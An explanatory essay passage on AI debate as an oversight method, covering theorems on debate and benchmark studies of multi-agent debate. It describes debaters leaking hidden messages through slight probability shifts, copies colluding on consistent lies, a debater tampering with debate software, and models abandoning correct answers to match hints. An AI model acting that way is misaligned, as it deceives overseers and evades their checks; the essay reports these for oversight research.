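*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by covering fewer questions. It applies to questions that could be settled by a chain of steps of manageable length, where some steps need human judgment. In the basic version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Bob can find an error by going through the steps in order. Alice couldn't use her trick with RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

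The honest side wins with work that grows polynomially with the size of the question, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The motivating example is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts would have to judge only a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

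The same paper also addresses the problem of random processes. At each step Alice states the probability of an outcome, such as heads, and each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. The toss counts as heads if the sum of the two numbers, minus any whole part, is no greater than Alice's probability. If she says 0.5 and the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the sum of 1.3 becomes 0.3, so the toss is heads. The result is random as long as one debater's number is random and the other debater chose without seeing it, so Alice can't arrange 100 heads in a row. If Bob thinks her probability is wrong, he can stop the debate and have the judge test that step.

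This version assumes that small errors in the step probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. If each probability is off by at most some small amount, the chance of a given final answer can change by at most K times that amount. The work required to resolve a challenge depends on K. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the rules with explicit constants, and with K equal to 1 the judge needs about 20 million samples of the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to make the constants in such proofs small, so a practical version might need far fewer samples, but "a constant number of human judgments" doesn't necessarily mean a small number.

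A more basic limitation is that someone must be able to write the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For a large change to a computer program, Alice would have to fully document how and why every piece of the code works.

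*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how few bits (0s and 1s) of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the answer is computed by a circuit of a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes about 20 bits. The judge reads those, plus three more for the gate's output and two inputs. In general, the judge needs to read at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of gates, plus three.

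One proof shows that every problem debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge can also be settled by a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, no debate rules can reduce that number by more than a constant factor.

However, this result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help if Bob can't find the faulty gate. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. A lawyer could take all day to decide whether a clause is fair, even if the answer is a single yes or no.

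### Arguments that can survive a few errors

Requiring Alice to write everything out gives up much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to following a single line of argument, but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.

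Alice and Bob repeat this with the claim she picked, until a human judges the last claim. If Alice correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, she gains in proportion to how far off he is. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses by the same measure. Before the last round, Bob's probability is scored against the one his next set of estimates implies.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob can say that each has a 90% chance of being true but they are not all true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she argues for that claim in the same way, his next error is around 0.01. Alice earns very little, and Bob can maintain that her original claim is false without finding the flaw.

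According to the theorem, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every smaller claim can do well against any Bob, provided that her argument is stable. The theorem also guarantees that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward using only moderately more computation than she does. An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in the whole. Its sensitivity measures how much those errors can grow. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong and the conclusion therefore has at most a 4% chance, the sensitivity is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a sensitivity of 10.

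If the only arguments Alice can find are too sensitive, she may lose even when she is right. The paper treats this as the safer kind of mistake, because the rules can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. Bob's extra computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 512 for three claims but about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of the first preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

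The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts, she loses. Otherwise he picks one part at random, and the debate continues on that part.

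For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her claim is false, the real number is at most 49, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice had said that 50 papers supported the claim, the rules would let Bob reject her argument, because a single error would be enough to overturn it and he might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

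If a debate over a false answer goes through three levels, with at least a one in four chance of moving toward the error at each level, it has at least a one in 64 chance of reaching a visible error. Repeating the debate about 300 times would expose an error 99% of the time. Checking everything could mean examining 99 × 99 × 99 items, or almost a million.

Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy on every individual question: each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't need to know which of Alice's claims are false. The mathematical result is clearly better, but Bob is now more like an auditor doing spot checks than the opponent in the 2018 argument, who wins by knowing what is wrong with a lie.

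Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do substantially better on these problems if human judgment is available only as answers to questions. For many ordinary proofs, where every step has to be right, their method takes as much work as checking the whole argument. They leave open whether better rules could make use of Bob's ability to solve the problems Alice can solve.

### Honest answers with another purpose

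These theorems are about getting the right answer, but Holland and colleagues show that a debater can give the right answer and still use the debate for another purpose. In their example, a debater has to establish that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with accurate evidence chosen to hint that maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked it to settle.

They prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate about random processes. The judge has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities that Alice reports, so Alice can raise them all slightly to signal one thing or lower them all slightly to signal another. A small enough shift hardly affects her chance of winning against an honest Bob. But the information about her hidden message accumulates at least in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift, until the message is largely revealed. With K equal to 1, the shift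 has to be below 1/2,400, so this result guarantees a large leak only in debates with millions of rounds.

As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's reports lean in the same direction over many rounds. If the shift is large enough for this check to detect, Alice wins at most 1 time in 150, while an unbiased Alice who answers correctly still wins at least three times in five. The fix requires more work from the judge and covers only this kind of steady shift. A debater could still choose which true points to make and in what order. The theorem also measures what someone could infer from the debate, which may differ from what a judge would come to believe.

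### What the proofs assume about judges and training

The claim that lies are easier to refute than to sustain has been proved for arguments that a debater can write out in full, and for arguments that debaters can break into parts without making the conclusion too sensitive to errors. For these arguments, the debaters don't need to be exactly equally capable. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can beat a much more powerful liar, and in the spot-checking version, Bob only has to understand how the parts of Alice's argument fit together.

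The proofs still assume that the judge can settle the last narrow point. The 2023 paper and the two on stable arguments treat human judgment as an oracle, a box that returns an answer to any question. They also define the correct answer to the original question in terms of the oracle's answers. The version for random processes allows a judge to answer differently on different occasions, but a bias that most people share would be part of the oracle. An honest debater would then win by arguing for whatever follows from the biased judgments. The proofs therefore don't answer the objection about belief bias, and only experiments with real judges can show how much the bias matters.

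The theorems describe which strategies would win, but whether reinforcement learning on a language model would find them is still an empirical question. Li and colleagues say that training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, since the best strategy no longer changes with the opponent, but they haven't tested it by training debaters under their rules.

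## Multi-agent debate as a way to get more accurate answers

Most later versions of multi-agent debate build on a 2023 procedure by Du and colleagues. In it, copies of one model answer separately, then spend a fixed number of rounds reading one another's answers and revising their own.

The update prompt lists the other copies' solutions and asks the model to use them as "additional advice" in its new response. It doesn't ask the model to look for errors in the other answers, to defend its own or to win.

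The paper illustrates this with a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are therefore 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. One of two copies first answers 225. After reading the other copy's solution, it changes its answer to 560, which is also wrong, and it adopts 595 only in the next round.

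The correct answer spread, but the exchange doesn't show why. The mistaken copy may have found its own error, or it may have switched to the other answer because it kept seeing it. Both improve the accuracy score, but a copy that switches because of repetition will also adopt a wrong answer on other questions if that answer is repeated.

### Results on a 2023 model

Du and colleagues ran their main tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, with three copies debating for two rounds. They used 100 questions each for arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. For arithmetic, the model had to evaluate expressions with six numbers that mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication. In a fourth test, the model wrote short biographies of computer scientists, which the team checked against reference biographies.

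| Test | One copy | One copy revising its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 ± 4.7% | 72.1 ± 4.5% | 69.0 ± 4.6% | 81.8 ± 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 77.0 ± 4.2% | 75.0 ± 4.3% | 81.0 ± 3.9% | 85.0 ± 3.5% |
| MMLU | 63.9 ± 4.8% | 57.7 ± 5.0% | no result | 71.1 ± 4.6% |
| Biographies | 66.0 ± 2.2% | 68.3 ± 2.9% | no result | 73.8 ± 2.3% |

For the tests with 100 questions, the error ranges are mostly about one standard error, which is roughly how much a score would vary by chance with a different sample of questions. The clearest evidence that discussion improves on a vote comes from arithmetic, where the gain was almost 13 points. On GSM8K, debate got only four more questions right than the vote, and the two error ranges overlap.

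The other two rows are harder to interpret because they have no vote to compare with. It's unclear how to take a vote on biographies, but it would have been easy on MMLU, where each question has four options. The MMLU gain from 63.9% to 71.1% could therefore come from the discussion or just from having three answers instead of one, and the ranges around those two scores overlap. A debate also runs the model at least twice as often as a vote among the same number of copies, so even the arithmetic comparison doesn't use equal amounts of computation. These results come from an early 2023 model and are weak evidence of what debate would add to a stronger one.

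Du and colleagues report that in some debates every copy started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote on the starting answers couldn't have done. They also had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 20 GSM8K problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone 11, and the two together 17. This is encouraging, but 20 problems are too few to rely on.

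Debates lasted longer when the update prompt asked agents to treat the others' opinions as additional advice than when it asked for a new response based on those opinions. In general, the team found that agents gave better final answers when prompts made them more "stubborn" about their own solutions. The team thought the models were otherwise rather agreeable, perhaps because developers had trained them on human feedback.

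It makes sense that some resistance to changing answers helps, because copies that agree too readily settle on an answer before any of them has checked it. But a copy that never changed its answer would gain nothing from the discussion, and the prompt gives it no independent way to tell which answers to keep.

The groups sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. In one debate in the paper's appendix, about the cost of a concert, the correct answer of 40 comes up, but the copies then drop it for 38.4. Agreement among the copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A user who sees only the final answer also can't tell that a correct one came up earlier.

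### Two sides that have to disagree

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) aims to solve a problem with self-reflection, where a single model criticises and revises its own answer. The team found that the model mostly sticks to what it said before. They use the term "degeneration of thought" for a model's failure to produce new ideas through reflection once it has become confident in an answer, even a wrong one. To demonstrate this, they made both self-reflection and debate run for five rounds and recorded by hand whether each response disagreed with the previous one. Disagreement was low under self-reflection.

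The results of Du and colleagues only partly fit the idea that a model revising its own answers repeats itself. When their model revised its answers, its MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 57.7%. If that drop isn't chance, the model was changing correct answers to wrong ones, not just repeating itself.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to give the model an opponent. One debater, the affirmative side, answers the question. A second, the negative side, is told that it disagrees and must give its reasons and its own answer. The team calls this attitude "tit for tat". After each round a judge, also a language model, decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. The debate stops when it has, but if three rounds pass without one, the judge must extract the best answer it can from the whole exchange.

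One of their examples is a Chinese sentence that literally means "eat up an enemy division". The verb can also mean "destroy", which is clearly the right sense. GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4 both translated it literally, and GPT-3.5 kept the literal version after reflecting on it. In the debate, the affirmative side proposed "eat up", and the negative side proposed "eliminate" because of the military context. The judge saw no clear winner after the first round. The affirmative side then objected that "eliminate" loses the image of devouring the enemy, the negative side repeated that the context calls for complete destruction, and the judge chose "eliminate".

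The team also wrote or collected 200 maths questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a circle rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. It turns four times, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn, but the tempting answer is three. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of the questions right alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 got 51.0% alone, so debate closed less than half of the gap between the two models. Debate produced about 2.5 times as much text as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

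In translation, debate raised GPT-3.5 to GPT-4's level or above. Professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5. On sentences with an ambiguous word, GPT-3.5 scored 3.14 alone and 3.78 with debate, while GPT-4 scored 3.41. Debate helped less on two kinds of sentence with ambiguous grammar, where GPT-3.5 with debate scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.

These tests suit the method unusually well because the team chose tasks on which a model's first answer tends to be wrong, so an opponent that always disagrees is useful. When GPT-4 played all three roles in 200 debates, the judge chose the negative side 124 times and the affirmative side 67 times, with 9 ties, and the team believes this preference contributes to the improvement. On questions that the model usually gets right the first time, the instruction to disagree would often make the second debater argue for a wrong answer.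 Debate still helped a little on GSM8K, where accuracy was 70.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 73.8% with debate.

The translations were worse when the team required the debaters to disagree on every point, which they did almost all the time. By default, the team told them only that they didn't need to agree fully, because the aim was to find the correct answer. The team speculates that a debate with forced disagreement becomes more about winning than about finding the truth. Irving and colleagues had hoped that, with suitable rules and training, trying to win would lead debaters to the truth.

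Longer debates didn't help much either. Most translation debates ended after one round. Among debates with a fixed number of rounds, those with one round scored best on an automatic measure of quality, but letting the judge decide when to stop scored higher still.

Giving the judge this much power makes its own quality important. Liang and colleagues warn that a language model may not be a fair judge when the debaters are different models. They had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5:

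| Affirmative side | Negative side | GPT-4 debater wins | GPT-3.5 debater wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 136 | 52 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

They conclude that the judge prefers the side that uses the same model as itself. That may be true, but these counts don't establish it, because GPT-4 was the better model on both main tasks and a fair judge would probably have preferred it too. A better test would compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, or add a judge that is neither of the two models. Their advice to use one model for every role, or a judge that is different from both debaters, is sensible either way.

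They also tried a weaker judge, the open model Vicuna-13B, and concluded that the choice of judge matters less than the choice of debaters. Their scores suggest that the judge still matters a good deal. GPT-3.5 alone has an average human rating of about 3.42, weighted by the number of sentences of each of the three kinds. Debates between two GPT-3.5 debaters scored 3.69 with GPT-3.5 as judge but only 3.47 with Vicuna, so most of the gain from debate disappeared with the weaker judge. On the automatic measure, the debates judged by Vicuna scored 83.2, slightly below the roughly 83.6 that GPT-3.5 reached without debate.

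### Which models hear from which

Later versions mostly keep the cycle of answering, reading and revising, but change who takes part in each step. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes a panel as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second can see what the first wrote. In Du and colleagues' procedure, every copy sees every other copy's answer, so three copies need six arrows and ten copies need ninety. With ten copies, each has to read nine answers before it revises its own.

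Adding debaters can become a problem because models can lose track of long inputs. Liang and colleagues found that the average rating of their translations fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. They read about a tenth of the debates and found that debaters tended to forget what others had said. Du and colleagues, however, found that accuracy in maths kept rising as they added copies of the model, up to seven.

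Tillmann finds similar disagreement across the rest of the literature. Several studies put the best panel size at three or four models, while others report gains with eight or twenty. The evidence on rounds is a little more consistent, with most gains leveling off or reversing after two to four. He also notes that many studies report no standard errors and few compare one kind of panel with another. A difference of a few points between two designs, measured in separate papers on different models, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

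Researchers have tried several ways of reducing how much each model has to read. Tillmann describes one in which models debate in small groups and pass only summaries to the other groups. Other methods rank the models during the debate and drop the ones that contribute least. Most debates end with a majority vote, a judge's decision, or agreement among all the models, usually with a limit on the number of rounds. Some methods weight each vote by the model's stated confidence, after correcting for overconfidence.

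*CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows each model answers only from peers that seem likely to help it. Before each round, a formula scores every speaker for every listener. The score is higher if the speaker is a larger model with more training data, has been more confident, has given answers unlike the listener's, and has taken part in more of the earlier exchanges. Each listener then gets answers only from speakers with at least an average score, and the panel takes a majority vote at the end.

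The test used five small models from different developers, with 100 examples from each of eight datasets. The average score was 69.4 with the formula, compared with 60.5 when every model received every other model's responses. A sparser network without the formula reached 62.7, so most of the gain seems to have come from choosing which models' responses to share rather than from sharing fewer. The formula relies on signs of competence and doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so it can favor a large, confident model that is wrong.

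TrueMAD, by contrast, adds messages. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the method, argues that the usual procedure shows each copy several conflicting answers but doesn't ask any copy to examine them. In TrueMAD, each copy reads every other copy's answer and writes advice to that copy. The advice can support the reasoning, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Each copy then revises its answer after reading the other answers and the advice it received, though it is free to ignore the advice.

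One study tested four copies of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, over five rounds of debate on competition maths problems (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and questions that tend to attract common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Test | One copy | Ordinary debate | Debate with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 23.1% | 29.8% | 35.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52.8% | 54.1% | 58.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 77.9% | 79.3% |

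The figures are averages over the individual copies' final answers. Ordinary debate hardly improved on a single copy except on AIME, and even there it had a weakness like the one in the concert example. From one round to the next, a copy with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a copy with a wrong answer was to correct it. Accuracy could still rise because far more copies started out wrong than right. With advice, a copy was about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

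Giving advice more than triples the number of model runs per question. Four copies that answer once and revise four times need 20 runs, and 12 pieces of advice for each round of revision bring the total to 68. When Bao and colleagues used the same number of extra runs for self-criticism or for notes addressed to no particular copy, accuracy was lower on all three tests. This suggests that addressing the advice to a particular copy helps, but they call the evidence supporting, not definitive, because each variant started from its own set of first answers.

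### How much comes from the 2018 proposal

The papers give little sign that this line of work grew out of the 2018 argument. Du and colleagues drew on *The Society of Mind*, in which Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued that intelligence arises from many simple parts working together. They mention the 2018 proposal only when discussing related work. In the 2024 conference version of their paper, they still describe the purpose as reaching "a common final answer".

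Liang and colleagues' method looks much more like the 2018 game, with two opposed sides and a judge, but the 2024 revision of their paper doesn't cite the 2018 proposal. They present debate as a basic feature of how people solve problems, and describe Du and colleagues' paper as concurrent with their own. Several teams seem to have developed similar methods at about the same time in 2023, as chat models good enough to respond to one another became widely available.

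A reference list may not include everything that influenced a paper. The idea of AI systems debating had been public for five years by then, and some of these researchers may have known about it without citing it. But the only evidence of a connection is that one team acknowledged a similarity, so it would be a mistake to describe multi-agent debate as the 2018 proposal put into practice.

Later papers mention the connection even less. Tillmann's review doesn't cite the 2018 proposal. It defines problem-solving as answering benchmark questions that have a known correct answer, so it doesn't cover supervising a system whose answers nobody can check. Bao and colleagues again credit Minsky and don't cite the 2018 proposal.

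Sun and colleagues cite three later works on oversight debate but treat them as further examples of multi-agent debate. They sort methods by whether the models speak in turn or all at once, which hides the difference in purpose between oversight debate and the other methods. They list *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and the late-2023 study among the methods in which language models speak in turn, although the main results of the first are theorems and the debaters in the second were human. They place the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues among the methods in which models respond all at once.

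## Which premises of the honesty argument multi-agent debate keeps

The table checks two versions of multi-agent debate against the six premises. In the consensus form, which Du and colleagues popularized, copies of one model read one another's answers and revise their own. In the tit-for-tat form, from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, one side answers, a second side is told to disagree, and a judge model decides on an answer. "Altered" means that something else serves part of the premise's purpose.

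| Premise | Consensus form | Tit-for-tat form |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed payoffs | Dropped: no copy gains or loses anything | Altered: the prompt asks for disagreement, but winning earns nothing |
| Training to near equilibrium | Dropped | Dropped |
| Lies that are easier to refute than to sustain | Altered: copies must find correct reasoning more convincing than mistakes | Altered: the judge must prefer a correction to the original mistake |
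| Debaters of matched strength | Kept, but the copies share errors | Kept when one model plays both sides, with the same drawback |
| A judge able to settle the last narrow point | Dropped: there is no judge | Altered: a model, often the same one, picks an answer from the whole exchange |
| Commitment to a stated answer | Dropped: revising is how the method works | Altered: one side must object, but either can change its answer |

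### Instructions in place of payoffs

In the 2018 game, Bob gains from an objection only if it helps persuade the judge, so he has a reason to look for the objection most likely to succeed. In the tit-for-tat form, the negative side is told to disagree, and a weak objection satisfies that instruction as well as a strong one. The opening prompt also tells both sides that the objective is to find the correct answer. When the affirmative side is right, the negative side can't follow both instructions.

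In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a critic's reward overrode its prompt, and not entirely for the better. By default, they prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and objected only to errors that mattered, but they rewarded it according to the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it had learned the same nitpicking as a critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution.

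Multi-agent debate gives models no reward that could pull them away from the prompt, so the other main influence on their behavior is habits from earlier training. One such habit is giving in to other people's opinions. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) added a confident but wrong hint from the user to GSM8K problems and found that accuracy fell by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, depending on the model. One model correctly worked out that 20 and 25 make 45, then answered 50 to match the hint.

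They then had another model, which didn't know the correct answer, criticise the reasoning in a polite or an authoritative tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 95.4% with the misleading hint, scored 94.4% after polite criticism and 98.0% after authoritative criticism. But on questions about cause and effect, an authoritative tone made GPT-3.5 more likely to abandon correct answers and no more likely to correct wrong ones.

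The numbers may not carry over to a current panel, because a user's hint is different from another copy's answer and these models are fairly old. But the experiment shows that when models have no payoff for agreeing or holding out, a change of tone can be enough to affect how often they keep a correct answer.

### A small game with three payoff rules

This illustrative game leaves out almost everything about real debates. Two debaters each choose whether to be honest or to lie. In the first version, an honest debater beats a liar with probability p, instead of 80% of the time as in the earlier example. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

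| | Opponent is honest | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 1/2 | p |
| Lie | 1 − p | 1/2 |

Switching from lying to honesty changes a debater's chance of winning by p − 1/2, whatever the opponent does. The best choice is therefore honesty when p is greater than 1/2 and lying when it is less.

The size of the gain matters too. If p is 0.51, an honest debater wins one more debate in a hundred than it would by chance. Detecting that advantage reliably would take around 10,000 debates, so training could easily miss it.

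The two debaters' chances of winning always add up to 1, so they can't both do better by cooperating. Irving and colleagues extend this to debaters who remember earlier debates. Such debaters could take turns letting each other's lies pass, but in a zero-sum game this would gain them nothing overall. This protection lasts only while the game stays zero-sum. They also consider a case where one debater, Alice, breaks into the debate software and changes it so that both sides always win.

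Now suppose two debaters, both copies of the same model, are rewarded for agreeing. Each can give the true answer or one particular false answer, and each earns 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't.

| | Other copy gives the true answer | Other copy gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 1 | 0 |
| Give the false answer | 0 | 1 |

Agreeing on the true answer and agreeing on the false answer are both equilibria, because a copy that switches alone loses its reward. If one copy gives the false answer more than half the time, the other earns more reward on average by giving it too.

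A bonus for true answers makes a shared error unstable only if it is larger than the reward for agreeing. Suppose agreeing earns 1 and a true answer earns another 0.5. Two copies that agree on the truth get 1.5 each, and two that agree on the error get 1 each. Both would do better if they switched to the truth together, but a copy that switches alone loses 1 and gains only 0.5.

Irving and colleagues admit in their 2018 paper that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They conclude that one apparent remedy, rewarding both debaters when both are honest, makes the problem worse, because debate relies on one debater pointing out the flaws in what the other says. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the debaters could "collude and make statements that sound consistent but are both lies". They also note that the risk of training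 for deception isn't specific to debate.

In some preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried a milder change by allowing draws. The results were similar to or worse than those from training with no critic. The researchers give few details, and a draw doesn't necessarily reward agreement as fully as the game above does, so this is only slight evidence for the warning.

Under the third rule, every payoff is zero, so no copy can gain by switching answers, and every combination of answers is an equilibrium. The game therefore gives no basis for predicting which answers the copies will choose. The same is true of both forms of multi-agent debate. Du and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees their copies will converge on one answer. They report that the copies do converge, but as an observation rather than a prediction from the method's incentives.

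Without payoffs, the change in accuracy depends on how often copies correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones. Suppose that in one round, copies correct 10% of wrong answers and abandon 5% of right ones. On hard questions, where say 40% of the answers start out right, accuracy rises to 44%, because corrections add 6 points and abandoned answers subtract 2. On easy questions, where say 80% start out right, the same rates lower accuracy to 78%, because corrections add only 2 points and abandoned answers subtract 4.

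I wouldn't equate the 2018 warning with cases where a panel's discussion leads it to a wrong answer, as in the debate about the cost of a concert. The copies had nothing to gain by agreeing.

The warning would become more relevant if someone trained a model on the panel's answers. Du and colleagues suggest something similar, that debates could generate data for improving the original model. If developers kept whatever answers the copies agreed on, training would reinforce shared errors along with correct answers, and nothing would reward a copy for exposing the errors. Keeping only answers that match an answer key would avoid this, but it would limit the method to questions with known answers.

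### Copies that share their mistakes

A panel of copies automatically meets the condition that debaters be equally strong, but the copies also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Suppose three copies of a model each get 20% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.8% of questions. If every mistake comes from a shared misconception, all three are wrong on the same 20%, and no copy has a better answer to offer on those questions. Real panels presumably fall in between.

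Du and colleagues found that copies of a model tended to give different answers when the model was uncertain of a fact, then quickly reached a consensus that was usually more accurate. When the copies all gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade any of them to change it. The team suggests that ease of persuasion could measure a model's confidence. That seems plausible, but it also means that discussion probably helps least with errors that every copy makes confidently, where help is most needed.

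Different models can make different mistakes, which gives them more to learn from one another. In a problem that Du and colleagues gave to ChatGPT and Bard, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The answer is 160 minutes: 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download. ChatGPT first answered 120 and Bard answered 100. Both wrongly treated the part she had already downloaded as saved. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT corrected its answer to 160.

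The team also gave copies of one model different roles, such as professor, doctor and mathematician. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% to 74.2%, but on 100 questions that is about three more correct answers, which could easily be chance.

Instructing copies of a model to disagree changes their wording more than their accuracy. Liang and colleagues measured how much the wording of a revised or rival translation differed from the first one, and the diversity score was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate. The human-judged error rate on ambiguous sentences fell only from 29.0% to 24.8%. The second debater often reworded the translation without getting the meaning right.

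Oversight debate between copies of one model has the same weakness. But when Bob is able to find a flaw, the reward gives him a reason to look for it, and training can make him better at finding it. A copy in a multi-agent debate checks only as much as its prompt happens to make it check.

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing text. They think this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Neither form of multi-agent debate gives debaters this access. Du and colleagues present needing only a model's text output as an advantage of their method.

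### Mistakes that nobody is defending

The premise about refutation concerns lies, but a wrong answer in a panel is usually a mistake. A debater who wants to win with a false answer will choose the falsehood that is hardest to attack and build the best case for it. ChatGPT did neither when it miscounted Carla's download, and the mistake was easy to fix once another answer prompted it to look again.

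The tit-for-tat form comes closer to the premise, because the two sides argue and a judge compares their cases. But the first side's error is typically a natural misreading, such as translating a Chinese verb literally, and nobody has trained that side to make the error persuasive.

Benchmark gains from multi-agent debate are therefore evidence that models can often correct accidental errors when they see another attempt. Oversight debate would probably fail without this ability. But the main doubts about the premise concern arguments that a debater has a reason to make hard to check, such as obfuscated arguments. A panel of prompted copies would rarely produce these, so its success is weak evidence that debate can deal with them.

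### Answers checked against a key

Oversight debate needs a reliable judge because training can teach debaters to exploit the judge's errors. In the tit-for-tat form, if the judge picks the wrong side, the answer to that question is wrong, but the debaters don't get better at fooling the judge on later questions.

This may be why Liang and colleagues could give the judge such a broad task. The judge's instructions are to evaluate both sides' answers and decide which is correct, and no rule narrows the dispute first. When the same model plays all three roles, the judge is as capable as the debaters, so the setup doesn't test whether a weaker judge could decide correctly.

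Researchers then compare the final answers with an answer key or rate them in some other way, but they don't use the scores to train the debaters. Even a fairly rough grader is acceptable here, because no model is learning to exploit its flaws. To score the biographies, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT compare each one with known facts about the person, and they ignored any fact on which it answered "uncertain". If they had used this score as a reward, a model could have learned to write vague biographies that left the grader uncertain about everything the model might get wrong.

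Experiments on oversight debate often use answer keys too, to show whether the method would have worked without them. For this reason, Irving and colleagues didn't train the judge and the debaters together in their experiment with handwritten digits. They explain that doing so "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", which debate is supposed to do without. Someone who uses a panel on a question with no known answer has no key either, and has to hope that the panel's accuracy on benchmarks carries over, because nothing in the method was designed to make the answer trustworthy when nobody can check it.

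### Changing an answer without losing

One of the MMLU questions in the paper by Du and colleagues is about a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labeled with the product of the integers on the three faces that meet there, and the eight labels add up to 1,001. The task is to find the sum of the six integers. Adding the two integers on each pair of opposite faces gives three sums, and the product of these sums equals the total of the labels. Since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the three sums are 7, 11 and 13, so the six integers add up to 31.

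Three copies first answered 18, 1,001 and 31. After one round, all three answered 31. A vote on the first answers would have been a three-way tie, so the panel improved only because two copies gave up their first answers.

Under the 2018 rules, a debater who gives up its first answer loses. This rule suits fully trained debaters but makes much less sense for copies whose first answers are closer to rough drafts. If winning had depended on defending a first answer, the two mistaken copies would have had a reason to keep defending theirs.

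Without commitment, though, refuting an answer settles less, because the debater can switch to another. In the treasure-chest example, a copy moved from one wrong answer to another before reaching the right one, and the procedure would have let it switch again. The tit-for-tat form is in between, because the second side's prompt commits it to opposing the first but doesn't bind either side to a particular answer.

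### What the 2018 paper has in common with multi-agent debate

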